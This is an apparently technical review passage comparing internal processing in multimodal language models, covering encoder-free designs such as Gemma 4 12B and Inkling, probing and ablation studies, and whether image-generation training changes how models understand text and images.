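Muse Spark Open has separate encoders for images and sound, and Gemma 4 12B has none. Researchers who choose a proxy by matching training designs have to consider this difference, while those who pick the strongest open model have to hope it matters little. If models develop similar internals despite processing inputs differently, a mismatch in fusion design between the proxy and the closed system is a small problem. Otherwise, years of findings from LLaVA and Qwen models may not apply to a closed system without encoders.

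Two models can have similar stages, representations or causal routes. Their stages are similar if they do the same jobs in the same order, such as detecting textures before objects. Their representations are similar if photographs whose vectors are close together in one model also have vectors that are close together in the other. Their causal routes are similar if their answers depend on the same positions and connections, which researchers can establish only by intervening on them. Evidence of one kind of similarity is weak evidence of another. For example, Chameleon and LLaVA-OneVision can both name the animal in a photograph, but only Chameleon sends the information through its end-of-image marker.

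### Two models without encoders

Most Gemma 4 models cut a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, run them through a vision encoder, and pool each block of nine patches into one vector. Gemma 4 12B takes in each 48-by-48-pixel block directly. With three colour values per pixel, a block is 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get 3,840 numbers, the width of its residual stream.

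The matrix has 6,912 × 3,840 weights, or about 26.5 million. According to Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B*, the model also adds the block's position in the picture, using one table for horizontal position and another for vertical. Each table has 1,120 × 3,840 entries, so together they add 8.6 million parameters. That brings the total to the 35 million that El Abd and colleagues report. These parameters replace an encoder with 550 million.

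This small module has no attention, so it processes each block alone. The block showing a dog's snout enters the language model without influence from the block showing its ear. The model has to relate the two in its 48 ordinary layers.

Sound enters even more directly. A 16 kHz recording has 16,000 samples per second, so 40 milliseconds of it is 640 numbers. A single linear map turns these into a vector of 3,840 numbers. Each vector takes up one position, so one second of sound takes up 25. The smaller Gemma 4 models use a 305-million-parameter encoder instead.

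The 12B model and Gemma 4 31B make a poor natural experiment, even though Google describes them as having the same decoder structure. They differ in size, only the 12B model accepts audio, and the 31B model learned from the outputs of a frozen image encoder.

The other model is Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, and it comes in two sizes. The company lists the larger one with 66 layers and 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active per token. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists the smaller one with 42 layers and 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The study described below used Inkling-Small, so its layer numbers don't apply to the larger model.

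Inkling is encoder-free in a looser sense than Gemma. It passes each 40-by-40-pixel patch through a four-layer network, where Gemma uses a single matrix, and it receives sound as a spectrogram, which records how strong the sound is at each frequency. Thinking Machines Lab calls the architecture encoder-free in its launch post, but the model card mentions a "hierarchical patch encoder". The company has since changed the design, and Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, has a vision encoder with 292 million parameters (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*).

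### Whether early layers take over the encoder's job

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the early layers of both models learn to work like the missing encoders. A separate image encoder never receives the user's question or a sound clip, so neither can affect its output. An implicit encoder should therefore produce nearly the same vectors whatever else is in the prompt.

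To test this on sound, the researchers paired 1,000 recordings of speech with an unrelated sentence and a plain grey gradient. They then changed the sentence to an instruction to transcribe the speech or identify the emotion, replaced the gradient with a photograph, or changed both. They compared the audio vectors from each version with those from the neutral one using centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, this is

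CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where each row of X and Y is the vector for one item in one of the two versions, after subtracting the average. A score of 1 means that the two sets of vectors have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall scale.

In Gemma, the score stayed well above 0.9 until layer 12 and then fell gradually. When the researchers gave the model 797 photographs with no caption, the right caption or captions from other photographs, the image vectors also hardly changed until layer 12. Inkling-Small's audio vectors stayed almost the same until the last layer, and its image vectors became only slightly sensitive to the text after layer 10.

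These comparisons are correlational. For the causal part of the study, the researchers used OmniBench, which has 1,142 multiple-choice questions that each require both a picture and a sound clip. They ran the question, picture and sound through the model separately up to some layer L, with padding in place of the missing inputs. They then combined the three sets of vectors and ran the remaining layers on the result. This should lower accuracy if the model depends on the modalities interacting before layer L.

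| | Gemma 4 12B | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Separate runs up to about layer 12 | About normal | About normal |
| Separate runs up to much later layers | About 25%, the level of guessing | About 37% |

This is good causal evidence that neither model needs interaction between modalities in roughly its first 12 layers to answer these questions. It is less informative about what those layers do. Gemma normally scores only 15 points above guessing, and with 1,142 questions the sampling error on its accuracy is about 1.5 points, so the test could miss a small contribution from early interaction. Gemma's usual input order also puts text before images and sound, and each position attends only to earlier ones, so the question text could not have drawn on them anyway.

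Harwath and colleagues tested only encoder-free models, which is a more serious gap. An encoder-plus-projector model might also tolerate separate processing in its first language-model layers. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, information about the number of dots in a picture stays at the image positions until about layer 15. If such models passed the same test, 12 layers of separate processing would be a common feature of multimodal models rather than a sign that those layers had replaced an encoder.

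The Inkling-Small results also show that vector similarity can be misleading. The model's image and audio vectors barely changed with context at any depth, yet processing the inputs separately beyond layer 12 reduced its accuracy. The researchers found a likely explanation in the boundary tokens between segments, whose vectors changed sharply after layer 12 when the model processed the inputs together. Inkling-Small therefore seems to store much of its cross-modal information in these few tokens. This resembles Chameleon's narrow gate, but nobody has shown that Inkling's answers depend on the boundary tokens. Blocking attention to them would be a simple test.

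### How good the implicit encoders are

If the early layers replace an encoder, their vectors should be useful for the same tasks as an encoder's. Harwath and colleagues trained small classifiers on the first 12 layers and compared them with dedicated speech and image encoders.

For properties of a whole recording, Gemma did about as well as HuBERT Large, a standard speech encoder. It spotted keywords with 96.8% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for HuBERT, and recognised emotions with 66.8% accuracy, compared with 67.6%. It did much worse than HuBERT on tasks that need moment-to-moment detail. A speech recogniser built on Gemma's early layers got 9.6% of words wrong, compared with 3.6% for HuBERT Large and 19.1% for Inkling-Small.

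The image results were weaker. A classifier using Gemma's layer 10, the best of the first 12, identified cat and dog breeds with 54% accuracy, compared with 93% using the image encoder SigLIP 2. On satellite photographs the gap was smaller, with 83% for Gemma and 86% for SigLIP 2. Gemma may extract breed information in later layers, which the researchers did not include in this comparison, but its first 12 layers don't match a good encoder. A study that treats layer 12 of Gemma as equivalent to the output of Qwen3-VL's encoder would therefore be comparing different stages of image processing.

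In a separate experiment, Harwath and colleagues estimated how many parameters the audio stage needs by training smaller networks to reproduce the audio vectors from Gemma's first 12 layers. Those layers have 2.73 billion parameters, which also process text and images. A network with 200 million parameters, about 7% as many, kept most of the performance, although its word error rate rose from 9.6% to 12%. The audio stage is therefore small enough to separate from the rest of the network, and smaller than the 305-million-parameter audio encoder in the two smallest Gemma 4 models.

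### Following speech through 48 layers

Because Gemma 4 12B has no audio encoder, probes of its language model can follow speech all the way from the sound wave.

In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) ran 4,620 recorded sentences through the pretrained version of Gemma without a text prompt. They trained linear probes on the initial vectors and on the output of each of the 48 layers. They tested each probe on speakers it had not been trained on, except when the task was to identify the speaker. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed far worse.

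| Property | Best layer | Layers within 95% of the best score | Best score | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 4 | 3–4 | 0.93 (R²) | 0.00 |
| Loudness | 5 | 2–7 | 0.94 (R²) | 0.00 |
| Speaker, out of those in the training set | 6 | 3–8 | 99.7% correct | 0.2% |
| Whether the vocal cords are vibrating | 7 | 2–13 | 0.87 (F1) | 0.35 |
| Recorded gender | 8 | 1–33 | 1.00 (F1) | 0.41 |
| Dialect region | 10 | 8–10 | 0.25 (F1) | 0.03 |
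| Speech sound, out of 57 | 11 | 8–11 | 0.65 (F1) | 0.00 |
| Start of a word | 11 | 8–12 | 0.76 (F1) | 0.47 |

R² is the share of the variation the probe accounts for, and F1 is a score averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect. The third column matters more than the second, because small fluctuations can decide which of several good layers scores highest. The table supports a rough order, with the physical properties of the sound first and speech sounds and word boundaries later.

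After layer 12, some of the information becomes much harder to read than the rest. The score for speech sounds falls to 0.13 by layer 24. Speaker identification falls from nearly perfect to 1.6%, while pitch remains partly readable (R² of 0.46) and gender remains easy to read. A researcher who probed only the second half of the network might conclude that Gemma never represents who is speaking.

Harwath and colleagues found a similar order with a different method, measuring how closely each layer's vectors correlated with spectrograms, speech sounds, words and sentence meanings. In Gemma, the correlation with spectrograms peaked at layer 3, with speech sounds at layer 8 and with words at layer 9. Similarity to the meaning of the whole sentence began to rise at layer 10 and stayed high. Inkling-Small followed nearly the same sequence, and the early part of the sequence also appeared in dedicated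 speech encoders such as HuBERT. The two studies used different versions of Gemma, one pretrained and one instruction-tuned, which makes their agreement more convincing.

This is the best evidence that models with different inputs develop similar stages. But some of the agreement may reflect the structure of speech, since any system that turns sound waves into sentences probably has to identify speech sounds before meanings. We can infer little from a shared order about how either system carries out a step.

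The probing results don't establish causation either, as Rahul and colleagues say. Researchers have developed suitable causal tests on other audio models. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) replaces a recording with silence of the same length, which removes the speech but keeps the number of audio positions the same. It then restores internal vectors from the original run to see which ones bring back the original answer.

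Attention knockout tests which routes information takes through a model. To stop position i from attending to position j, a researcher sets the attention score Mᵢⱼ to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) uses this to test whether information passes from the audio positions directly to the answer or goes through the words of the prompt first. It describes the route as dependent on the task. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) blocks attention from generated words to audio or video positions at different layers to find where sound fails to reach a caption.

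Running these tests on Gemma 4 12B would show whether its answers use the speech information that the probes found around layer 11. For now, the layer numbers are a poor guide to closed systems that accept sound. The audio encoder in Muse Spark Open, and probably in Muse Spark 1.3, supplies 12.5 vectors per second, half as many as Gemma receives. It may also do much of the processing that Gemma does in its first 12 layers.

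### Two models with encoders that mix images and text differently

The results so far suggest that different fusion designs can lead to similar stages. But models that all use encoders can still differ from each other, as a study of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B shows. *Through the LENS* (Kachko, Lapid and colleagues, 2026) examines where image and text vectors begin to occupy the same regions of the residual stream in these two models.

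Their method, LENS, divides the vectors at one layer into 8,192 neighbourhoods. It describes each vector x in neighbourhood k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the neighbourhood's centre, Wₖ contains 10 directions in which its members vary, z gives the vector's position along those directions, and ε is noise. The researchers collected similar numbers of image and text vectors from captioned pictures and assigned each vector to its most probable neighbourhood. They called a neighbourhood mixed if neither images nor text made up 80% of its members. One mixed neighbourhood in Qwen3-VL, for example, contained pictures of polar bears and words about them.

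| Depth | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 mixed neighbourhoods (layer 8) | 464 (layer 9) |
| Middle | 55 (layer 16) | 61 (layer 18) |
| Late | 472 (layer 29) | 128 (layer 27) |

LLaVA mixes images and text more as depth increases. Qwen3-VL mixes them early, largely separates them again, and then mixes them a little more near the end. These patterns stayed the same when the researchers changed the 80% threshold. But even at the highest counts, fewer than 6% of neighbourhoods were mixed, so most of the space in both models remained divided.

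The curves are also rough, with only three layers per model, and the late layers are at different relative depths. Layer 29 of 32 is about 91% of the way through LLaVA, while layer 27 of 36 is 75% of the way through Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL might mix images and text much more in its last nine layers.

Kachko and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-VL mixes early because of DeepStack, which adds image features to its first three layers. This is plausible, but the comparison can't show it because the models also have different encoders, language models and training. Alibaba trained all of Qwen3-VL on about 2.1 trillion tokens, far more than LLaVA-1.5's multimodal training, and this could have moved image vectors closer to text without DeepStack. Earlier evidence also gives reason for doubt. When Du and colleagues changed an object's colour only in the features that DeepStack adds, none of Qwen3-VL-8B's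 answers changed, though those features could still shift the vectors in ways that a question about colour doesn't detect. A direct test would be to remove DeepStack from Qwen3-VL, retrain the model on the same data, and count the mixed neighbourhoods again.

### Sharing a region is different from influencing the answer

Kachko and colleagues also intervened on the models, and the results separate geometry from causal influence. They moved vectors part of the way towards the centre of a chosen neighbourhood:

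x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

They then scored, from 0 to 2, how well the output expressed the neighbourhood's concept in readable text. At layer 8 of LLaVA, which had no mixed neighbourhoods, moving the image vectors towards mostly image neighbourhoods gave a median score of 1.31, and moving them towards mostly text neighbourhoods gave 1.24. A concept from the text region could therefore affect the answer through the image positions before the two kinds of vector shared any region.

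The reverse happened near the end of the network. LLaVA had the most mixed neighbourhoods at layer 29, but changing only the image vectors there had little effect. The same was true at layer 27 of Qwen3-VL. By that depth, both models have probably moved the useful information to the text positions, as Qwen2.5-VL does when it counts dots.

These scores use the most successful value of α for each concept, so they show what an intervention can achieve, not what the model normally does. Even so, they suggest that relying on mixing counts alone can lead researchers to overestimate how much two models' causal routes differ. LLaVA and Qwen3-VL differ greatly in where images and text mix, but both stop responding to changes at the image positions in late layers.

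Models can also differ in how they represent an input when it first enters. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) tested how much of a picture's structure a decoder could recover from a model's image vectors. The vectors from Gemma 4 12B and Fuyu, an older encoder-free model, retained far more structure than those from Qwen3-VL and InternVL, and the number of values per image did not explain the gap. The difference matters for studies of privacy or adversarial pixels (small changes meant to mislead a model), even if all four models later identify the pictured object in the same way.

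### Matched models

Comparisons between finished models mix fusion design with everything else their developers chose. Two groups have trained models specifically to avoid this.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained pairs of models at 11 sizes, up to 44 billion total parameters. The models in each pair had the same language-model design, data, training settings and number of vectors per image, but one received images through a pretrained encoder and the other received them as raw patches. At every layer, they measured how far each position's vector had moved from its starting value. Image vectors moved away at much earlier layers in the encoder-free models, while text vectors changed in almost the same way in both.

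This fits the idea of an implicit encoder, and it suggests that findings about text processing are fairly safe to transfer between the designs. But we can't tell what the layers computed from how far a vector travels. The paired models also differed in more than whether they had an encoder. The encoder had already been trained separately, and in the main comparison only the encoder-free models let image positions attend to one another in both directions.

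Brown and colleagues went further and trained every part from scratch. They compared four arrangements: a pretrained encoder, an encoder trained along with the language model, no encoder, and extra weights for image positions in the language model's first eight layers. The last arrangement doesn't exactly match any of the four routes for the picture of a dog, and a closed system could be using it.

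With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the version with a jointly trained encoder averaged 44.4% on questions about images, and the encoder-free version averaged 39.0%. Adding extra image weights to the early layers of the encoder-free version raised its score to 45.0%. The model with these weights changed its image vectors mostly in the first eight layers, whereas the original encoder-free model kept changing them through layers 4 to 13. The image-processing stage thus seems to form wherever the network has capacity for it.

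Brown and colleagues' accuracy results conflict with those of Shukor and colleagues, who found about the same loss with and without an encoder. Brown and colleagues suggest that the earlier study may have set the encoder's learning rate too low, and that averaging the loss over text and images hid the encoder-free model's weakness on images. Equal average loss is therefore not good evidence that the two designs process images equally well.

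Another problem is that small encoder-free models may barely use the image. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) followed one such model as its training grew from 1 billion to 40 billion tokens. Its loss on document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52, but replacing the document with a blank image never raised the loss by more than 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from better language prediction. Chen and colleagues saw this change in their 8-billion-parameter model, where layer 12's attention to the image rose from 0.22 to 0.65 around a sudden drop in loss. A researcher who compared models before that point would find a mechanism missing and wrongly blame the fusion design.

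### The comparison that would decide the matter

A causal test on matched models is still missing. Both groups looked at how vectors, attention or the use of experts changed. Those changes can reveal stages and representations, but not the routes that answers depend on. The test would also have to vary training history, since LLaVA and Qwen3-VL show how easily its effects are confused with those of design.

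Brown and colleagues have already trained most of the necessary models. They built their arrangements both from scratch on mixed data and from a language model that had first learned from a trillion tokens of text. For each model, a researcher could block the text from reading the image positions, or only the end-of-image marker, and record how far accuracy falls. Write E(f, h) for that fall in a model with fusion design f and training history h. Then

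effect of design = E(encoder, h) − E(no encoder, h)

effect of training = E(f, mixed from the start) − E(f, text first)

The first difference is between models with the same training history, and the second is between models with the same design. Training each model several times, changing only the random seed, would show how large a difference arises by chance. The researcher should use only questions that all the models answer correctly, so that a weak model isn't mistaken for one that uses a different route. Matching layer numbers would be meaningless, because an image passes through 27 encoder layers and 28 language-model layers in one design and only the 28 language-model layers in another. It would be better to compare which positions carry the information, and in what order.

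Current evidence suggests that different designs process inputs in similar stages, most clearly for speech, but it doesn't settle whether the causal routes are also similar. A researcher could use a strong encoder-based model as a proxy for an encoder-free target with much more confidence if design had little effect on these routes. If the effect were large, any claim about routes in GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3 Pro would have to wait until their developers disclosed how images enter. For a closed model that takes in sound directly, it is reasonable to guess that speech sounds become readable before sentence meanings, but a specific result such as "speech sounds peak at layer 11" describes only Gemma 4 12B, the model in which it was found.

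## Whether learning to generate images or speech changes understanding

A model's internals may depend on what it has learned to produce as well as on how it takes in images and sound. Most open models used in interpretability research output only text, whereas Gemini Omni outputs video, and a developer may train a model to generate images without offering that function to customers. Training a network to draw a dog adjusts its weights to reduce errors in the drawing. If the same weights also process photographs of dogs, the training may change how the network processes those photographs, and a proxy that never learned to draw would not show the change.

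The size of any change depends on which weights the drawing errors reach. Let θ be the weights a model uses to understand its inputs, and suppose training minimises

L = L_text + λ L_image

where L_text measures errors in text, L_image measures errors in generated images, and λ sets their relative importance. Learning to draw then pushes the understanding weights in the direction −λ ∂L_image/∂θ. That term is zero if the developer freezes θ or trains a separate image generator. It can be large if the same weights do both jobs.

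### Janus: two visual paths through one network

Janus, which learned to generate images without developing a narrow gate, uses the same transformer layers to understand and generate images, but a different kind of image vector for each task. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Janus* that answering questions about an image requires information about what the objects are, while generating one requires local detail, so a single encoder has to compromise between the two.

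When a user asks what animal is in a photograph, Janus works like an encoder-plus-projector model, with SigLIP as the encoder. When the user asks for a drawing, Janus predicts a sequence of codes from a codebook of 16,384 entries. Each code covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a 384-by-384 picture takes 576 codes. A separate output layer scores the codes, but the predictions also depend on the layers that answer questions, so errors in drawing affect how those layers are trained.

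Wu and colleagues also took two designs, Janus's separate encoders and a single tokenizer for both understanding and generation, and trained versions of each that learned only to understand images. MMBench, like MMMU, is a set of questions about images, and POPE tests whether a model can tell which objects are in an image.

| Image encoding | Training | MMBench | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
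| One shared tokenizer | Understanding only | 62.1 | 83.9 | 27.5 |
| One shared tokenizer | Understanding and generation | 52.7 | 82.4 | 26.6 |
| Separate encoders | Understanding only | 70.6 | 85.9 | 28.8 |
| Separate encoders | Understanding and generation | 69.4 | 87.0 | 30.5 |

With a shared tokenizer, learning to generate images lowered the MMBench score by more than 9 points. With separate encoders, it lowered the score by about 1 point, and the other two scores rose slightly. These small differences may be due to chance because the table has only one result per version. Learning to generate images therefore seems to interfere with understanding mainly when both rely on the same image encoding. But the comparison measured only scores, and models with similar scores can differ internally, as the caption results for Emu3 and VILA-U showed.

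Janus-Pro keeps this design but uses more data and comes in a larger, 7-billion-parameter version. Its first training stage shows that a model can learn to generate images without any change to the layers that understand text. In *Janus-Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) froze the language model during this stage and trained only the adaptors and the image output layer, and the model could already generate reasonable pictures from category names. They unfroze the language model in the next stage, so learning to generate images may have changed those layers in the finished Janus-Pro.

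### BAGEL: separate weights, shared attention

BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, separates the two jobs further. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started from a Qwen2.5 text model and copied all its trainable weights to make a second transformer. The original, which they call the understanding expert, processes text and the vectors from an image encoder. The copy, the generation expert, processes only the compressed image vectors that BAGEL uses to generate images. Like Imagen 4, BAGEL generates images by gradually removing noise. Each position uses 7 billion of the model's 14 billion parameters.

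BAGEL's experts exchange information through attention at every layer. When the model generates a picture of a dog, the positions for the new picture attend to the words of the request, whose vectors come from the understanding expert. Training on image generation can therefore still change the understanding expert's weights, although less directly than in Janus.

Deng and colleagues compared this arrangement with an ordinary transformer and with one that duplicated only the MLPs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and the same data. Fully separate weights gave the lowest loss, especially for image generation. They suggest that the two objectives may pull the weights in different directions. The extra parameters probably explain part of the gain over the ordinary transformer, so the result is only moderate evidence that the objectives conflict.

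### Removing the direction between text and images

Benchmark scores can't show whether training on images changed the way a model reasons. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* tests this by intervening on ten models while they answer questions that contain no images. The researchers first compute a direction that separates text from images:

v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖

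where μ_text and μ_image are the average vectors for text and images. While the model processes a text-only question, they remove this direction from the residual stream:

h ← h − α(hᵀv)v

The dot product hᵀv measures how far h extends along v, and α sets how much of that to remove.

For example, suppose the vectors have only three numbers, with a text average of (4, 5, 1) and an image average of (1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For a word with h = (2, 1, 3), the dot product with v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With α = 1, the researchers subtract 2v, or (1.2, 1.6, 0), which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3). This new vector has a dot product of zero with v, so nothing remains along v. With α = 0.5, they would subtract half as much and get (1.4, 0.2, 3).

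The prompts contain no images, so if ablating the direction lowers accuracy, the model was using that direction to process text.

The main comparison uses two sets of text-only problems. In the navigation problems, the model must decide whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. In the logic problems, it must evaluate expressions such as "not (True and False)". In Chameleon-7B, removing v at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logic by 5.6. Selectivity is the change on logic, the control task, minus the change on navigation, the spatial task, which here is 5.6 − (−27.6) = 33.2 points.

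The effect was specific to this direction and to certain layers. The researchers tried 20 random directions on Chameleon, scaled to remove as much of each vector as removing v did, and none was as selective as v. Removing v at layer 20 left navigation almost unchanged.

These controls show that v affects Chameleon's answers, but they don't show that Chameleon lost an ability to reason about space. The navigation problems have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Chameleon scored 42% before the ablation and about 14% after it. To score that far below chance, a model must systematically give wrong answers or often give no usable answer. The researchers acknowledge that part of the change on such tasks reflects a shift in which answers Chameleon gives.

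Qwen3-VL-8B provides better evidence. It answered multiple-choice questions about how a described scene would look from another position, where guessing scores 25%. Removing its text–image direction reduced accuracy from 59% to 27% on the easier questions and from 69% to 26% on the harder ones. The model still answered almost every question, and removing any of five random directions instead changed its accuracy by at most 4 points. Qwen3-VL returns only text, so a model doesn't have to learn image generation to depend on such a direction.

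### Whether multimodal training created the effect

The researchers also applied Chameleon's direction to LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a similar architecture. Navigation fell by only 2.0 points, and they concluded that multimodal training largely introduced the effect in Chameleon. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, so its vectors and LLaMA's don't share a coordinate system. A direction from one should mean little in the other, even if LLaMA has its own equivalent.

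The comparison is more informative when the multimodal model started from the text model's weights. Janus-Pro started from DeepSeek-LLM, and its direction had no reliable selective effect in that model. BAGEL's direction lowered navigation scores by 5.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B, but it also lowered scores on the control tasks. In these two models, multimodal training seems to have changed what the direction does. Both models learned to understand and generate images, so we can't tell which kind of training was responsible.

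The Qwen vision models gave a different result. A direction from Qwen2.5-VL produced a selectivity of 18.5 points in Qwen2.5-7B, whose documented pretraining used only text. A direction from Qwen3-VL-8B produced about 34 points in the text model Qwen3-8B, but it also lowered performance on every task by roughly 5 points. In Qwen3-VL-8B itself, the direction produced 30 points and left the control task almost unchanged. The researchers describe this as multimodal training amplifying and purifying an existing structure. The Qwen3 figures support "purifying" better than "amplifying", because the effect was no larger in the vision model. Qwen3's training data is not fully public, so its text model may have learned from material related to images.

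### What the generation path contributes

BAGEL and Janus-Pro have two kinds of image vector, so the researchers computed two directions for each model. One separates text from images encoded for understanding, and the other separates text from images encoded for generation. In BAGEL, removing the generation direction gave a selectivity of 16.8 points. Removing the understanding direction gave −10.9 points, which was not significantly different from zero. In Janus-Pro, only the generation direction passed all the study's tests, with a selectivity of 8.0 points.

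The study describes these results as locating the causal direction in the generation path. The researchers obtained the direction from photographs encoded in the form that BAGEL uses for drawing, but they removed it from vectors that the understanding expert had computed. In Deng and colleagues' design, only image vectors for drawing pass through the generation expert, so BAGEL never uses that expert to solve a text-only navigation problem. Joint training may have led the understanding expert to represent spatial information along a direction that also helps with drawing.

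The understanding path also carries spatial information. A probe on BAGEL's understanding direction distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with 73% accuracy. However, removing that direction had no selective effect on spatial tasks, and neither did removing up to 32 directions at once. With 16 removed, scores fell by 20 points on the spatial tasks and 32 points on the control tasks. The researchers conclude that spatial information in this path is mixed with information the model needs for many tasks.

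The paths' roles are less distinct than these results suggest. At the same strength, removing BAGEL's generation direction also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points. In a separate run on Janus-Pro, removing the generation direction lowered the navigation score by 28.7 points, and removing the understanding direction lowered it by 24.0 points. Janus-Pro's image vectors on the understanding path are about ten times as long as its text vectors, so the understanding direction may mostly reflect this difference in length.

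The researchers also did not train the same model with and without image generation, which they say would be necessary to show that generation causes the difference between the paths. Wu and colleagues trained two versions for their Janus comparison that differ mainly in whether they learned to generate images, so those versions would suit this test well.

### Results by model size

The study tested Qwen3-VL at several sizes. The larger models seem to depend more on the direction when it is computed from images of random pixels, but not when it is computed from photographs. In a text-only task about coloured objects, removing the random-pixel direction reduced accuracy from 81% to 53% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 89% to 4% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Removing the photograph direction reduced accuracy to 3% in the smaller model and 7% in the larger.

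There is better evidence that the direction affects different things in the two models. The researchers described scenes in words, without mentioning spatial relations, and asked about the colours and materials of objects. Removing the direction reduced accuracy from 100% to 96% in the 8-billion-parameter model, but from 100% to 29% in the larger one. Three random directions, removed as a control, left the larger model at 100%. Someone who studied only the smaller model could have concluded that the direction mainly concerns space, which would be wrong for the larger one.

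Navigation results were inconsistent in the Qwen models. The ablation left Qwen3-VL-8B's navigation score nearly unchanged, so the main result from Chameleon-7B did not carry over to it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, navigation improved by 39 points in one set-up and fell by 13 in another. The viewpoint questions are a better basis for claims about Qwen3-VL than navigation.

Averaging the stored vectors for text and image tokens worked for Chameleon's 7B model, but the direction it produced in the 34B model had no selective effect. Neither did a direction computed from random image tokens. The researchers then passed real photographs through Chameleon's own tokenizer and collected vectors from complete sequences of images and text. Removing the resulting direction in layers 12 to 23 lowered the navigation score from 57.6% to 24.0% and left the logic score almost unchanged. When a study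 finds no such mechanism in a larger model, the measurement may therefore be at fault.

The same construction also worked in Chameleon-7B but produced a direction far from parallel to the original one. A model can evidently have more than one text–image direction that affects navigation, so it would be wrong to treat v as the only place where Chameleon stores spatial information.

The models cannot be ranked by effect size because the researchers constructed the directions differently across models. They used stored token vectors for Chameleon-7B, internal vectors at each layer for Qwen3-VL, and internal vectors from the generation path for BAGEL and Janus-Pro. They also varied the strength α and the number of layers. Chameleon's selectivity was 33.2 points and BAGEL's was 16.8, but this does not show that Chameleon depends on the direction twice as much.

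### What this means for proxies that return only text

Comparing where the ablation works is safer than comparing the size of its effect. The table includes Liquid, an open model whose developers trained an existing text model to generate images.

| Model | Learned to generate images? | Most effective layers |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Yes | 5 |
| Chameleon-34B | Yes | 12–23 and 36–47 |
| Emu3-Chat | Yes | 0–7 |
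| Liquid | Yes | 27 |
| BAGEL | Yes | 21–27 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Yes | 22–28 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | No | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B | No | 8 |

Learning to generate images does not by itself determine which layers matter, since early layers matter in Chameleon-7B and Emu3-Chat as well as in Qwen3-VL. Only late layers matter in Liquid, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which all started from a text model and then learned to generate images. That history might explain the pattern, but three models whose directions were built differently are too few to establish it.

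Qwen3-VL is therefore a reasonable proxy for studying whether a closed model uses structure connected with images when it reasons about text, but a poor basis for predicting which layer or direction matters in a closed model that also generates images. To predict that, a researcher would do better to repeat the experiment on BAGEL or Janus-Pro and check whether the finding holds.

The study's test questions were all text, so it doesn't show how learning to generate affects the way a model processes a photograph. A proxy that outputs only text might still mislead researchers about how an image-generating model gets from a picture of a dog to the word "dog". Researchers could test this directly by using activation patching with pairs of animal photographs in versions of one model trained with and without image generation.

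### Which part of a speaking model speaks

Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models take in text, images, audio and video, and return text or speech. They use two transformers, called the Thinker and the Talker. In the design described in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), encoders turn sound and images into vectors for the Thinker, which writes the answer as text. The Talker receives this text and the Thinker's internal representations, and predicts discrete speech codes. A small module fills in acoustic detail, and a decoder turns the codes into a sound wave.

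Suppose a user plays a recording of a bark and asks which animal made it. The Thinker receives one audio vector for every 160 milliseconds of sound and produces the word "dog". The Talker determines how the answer sounds, including its loudness and emotion. A researcher who wants to know how the model recognised the bark should therefore study the Thinker and can leave out the Talker at first.

*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for the previous generation's Talker. The Talker first learned from hundreds of millions of examples to map multimodal representations to speech. Alibaba then trained it on better data, on comparisons between preferred and rejected speech samples, and on particular voices. These stages could have changed the Thinker's understanding only if Alibaba used the speech errors to update the Thinker too, rather than keeping it frozen. In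 that case, the Thinker's internal states may differ from those of a model that only writes.

Alibaba reports that Qwen3.5-Omni performs as well on text and images as Qwen models of the same size that lack its audio and speech abilities, so adding those abilities is unlikely to have caused a large loss of understanding. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to generate speech, because the models also differ in their training on audio input.

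Researchers can't examine the weights of the newest Qwen omni models. When Qwen3.5-Omni launched, The Decoder reported that Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen3-Omni but not those of the new model. Qwen3.5-Omni's successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, came out in September 2026. 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes API access to the model and mentions only two open-source releases, both software tools. Qwen3-Omni, with 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active per token, is therefore the practical choice from this family.

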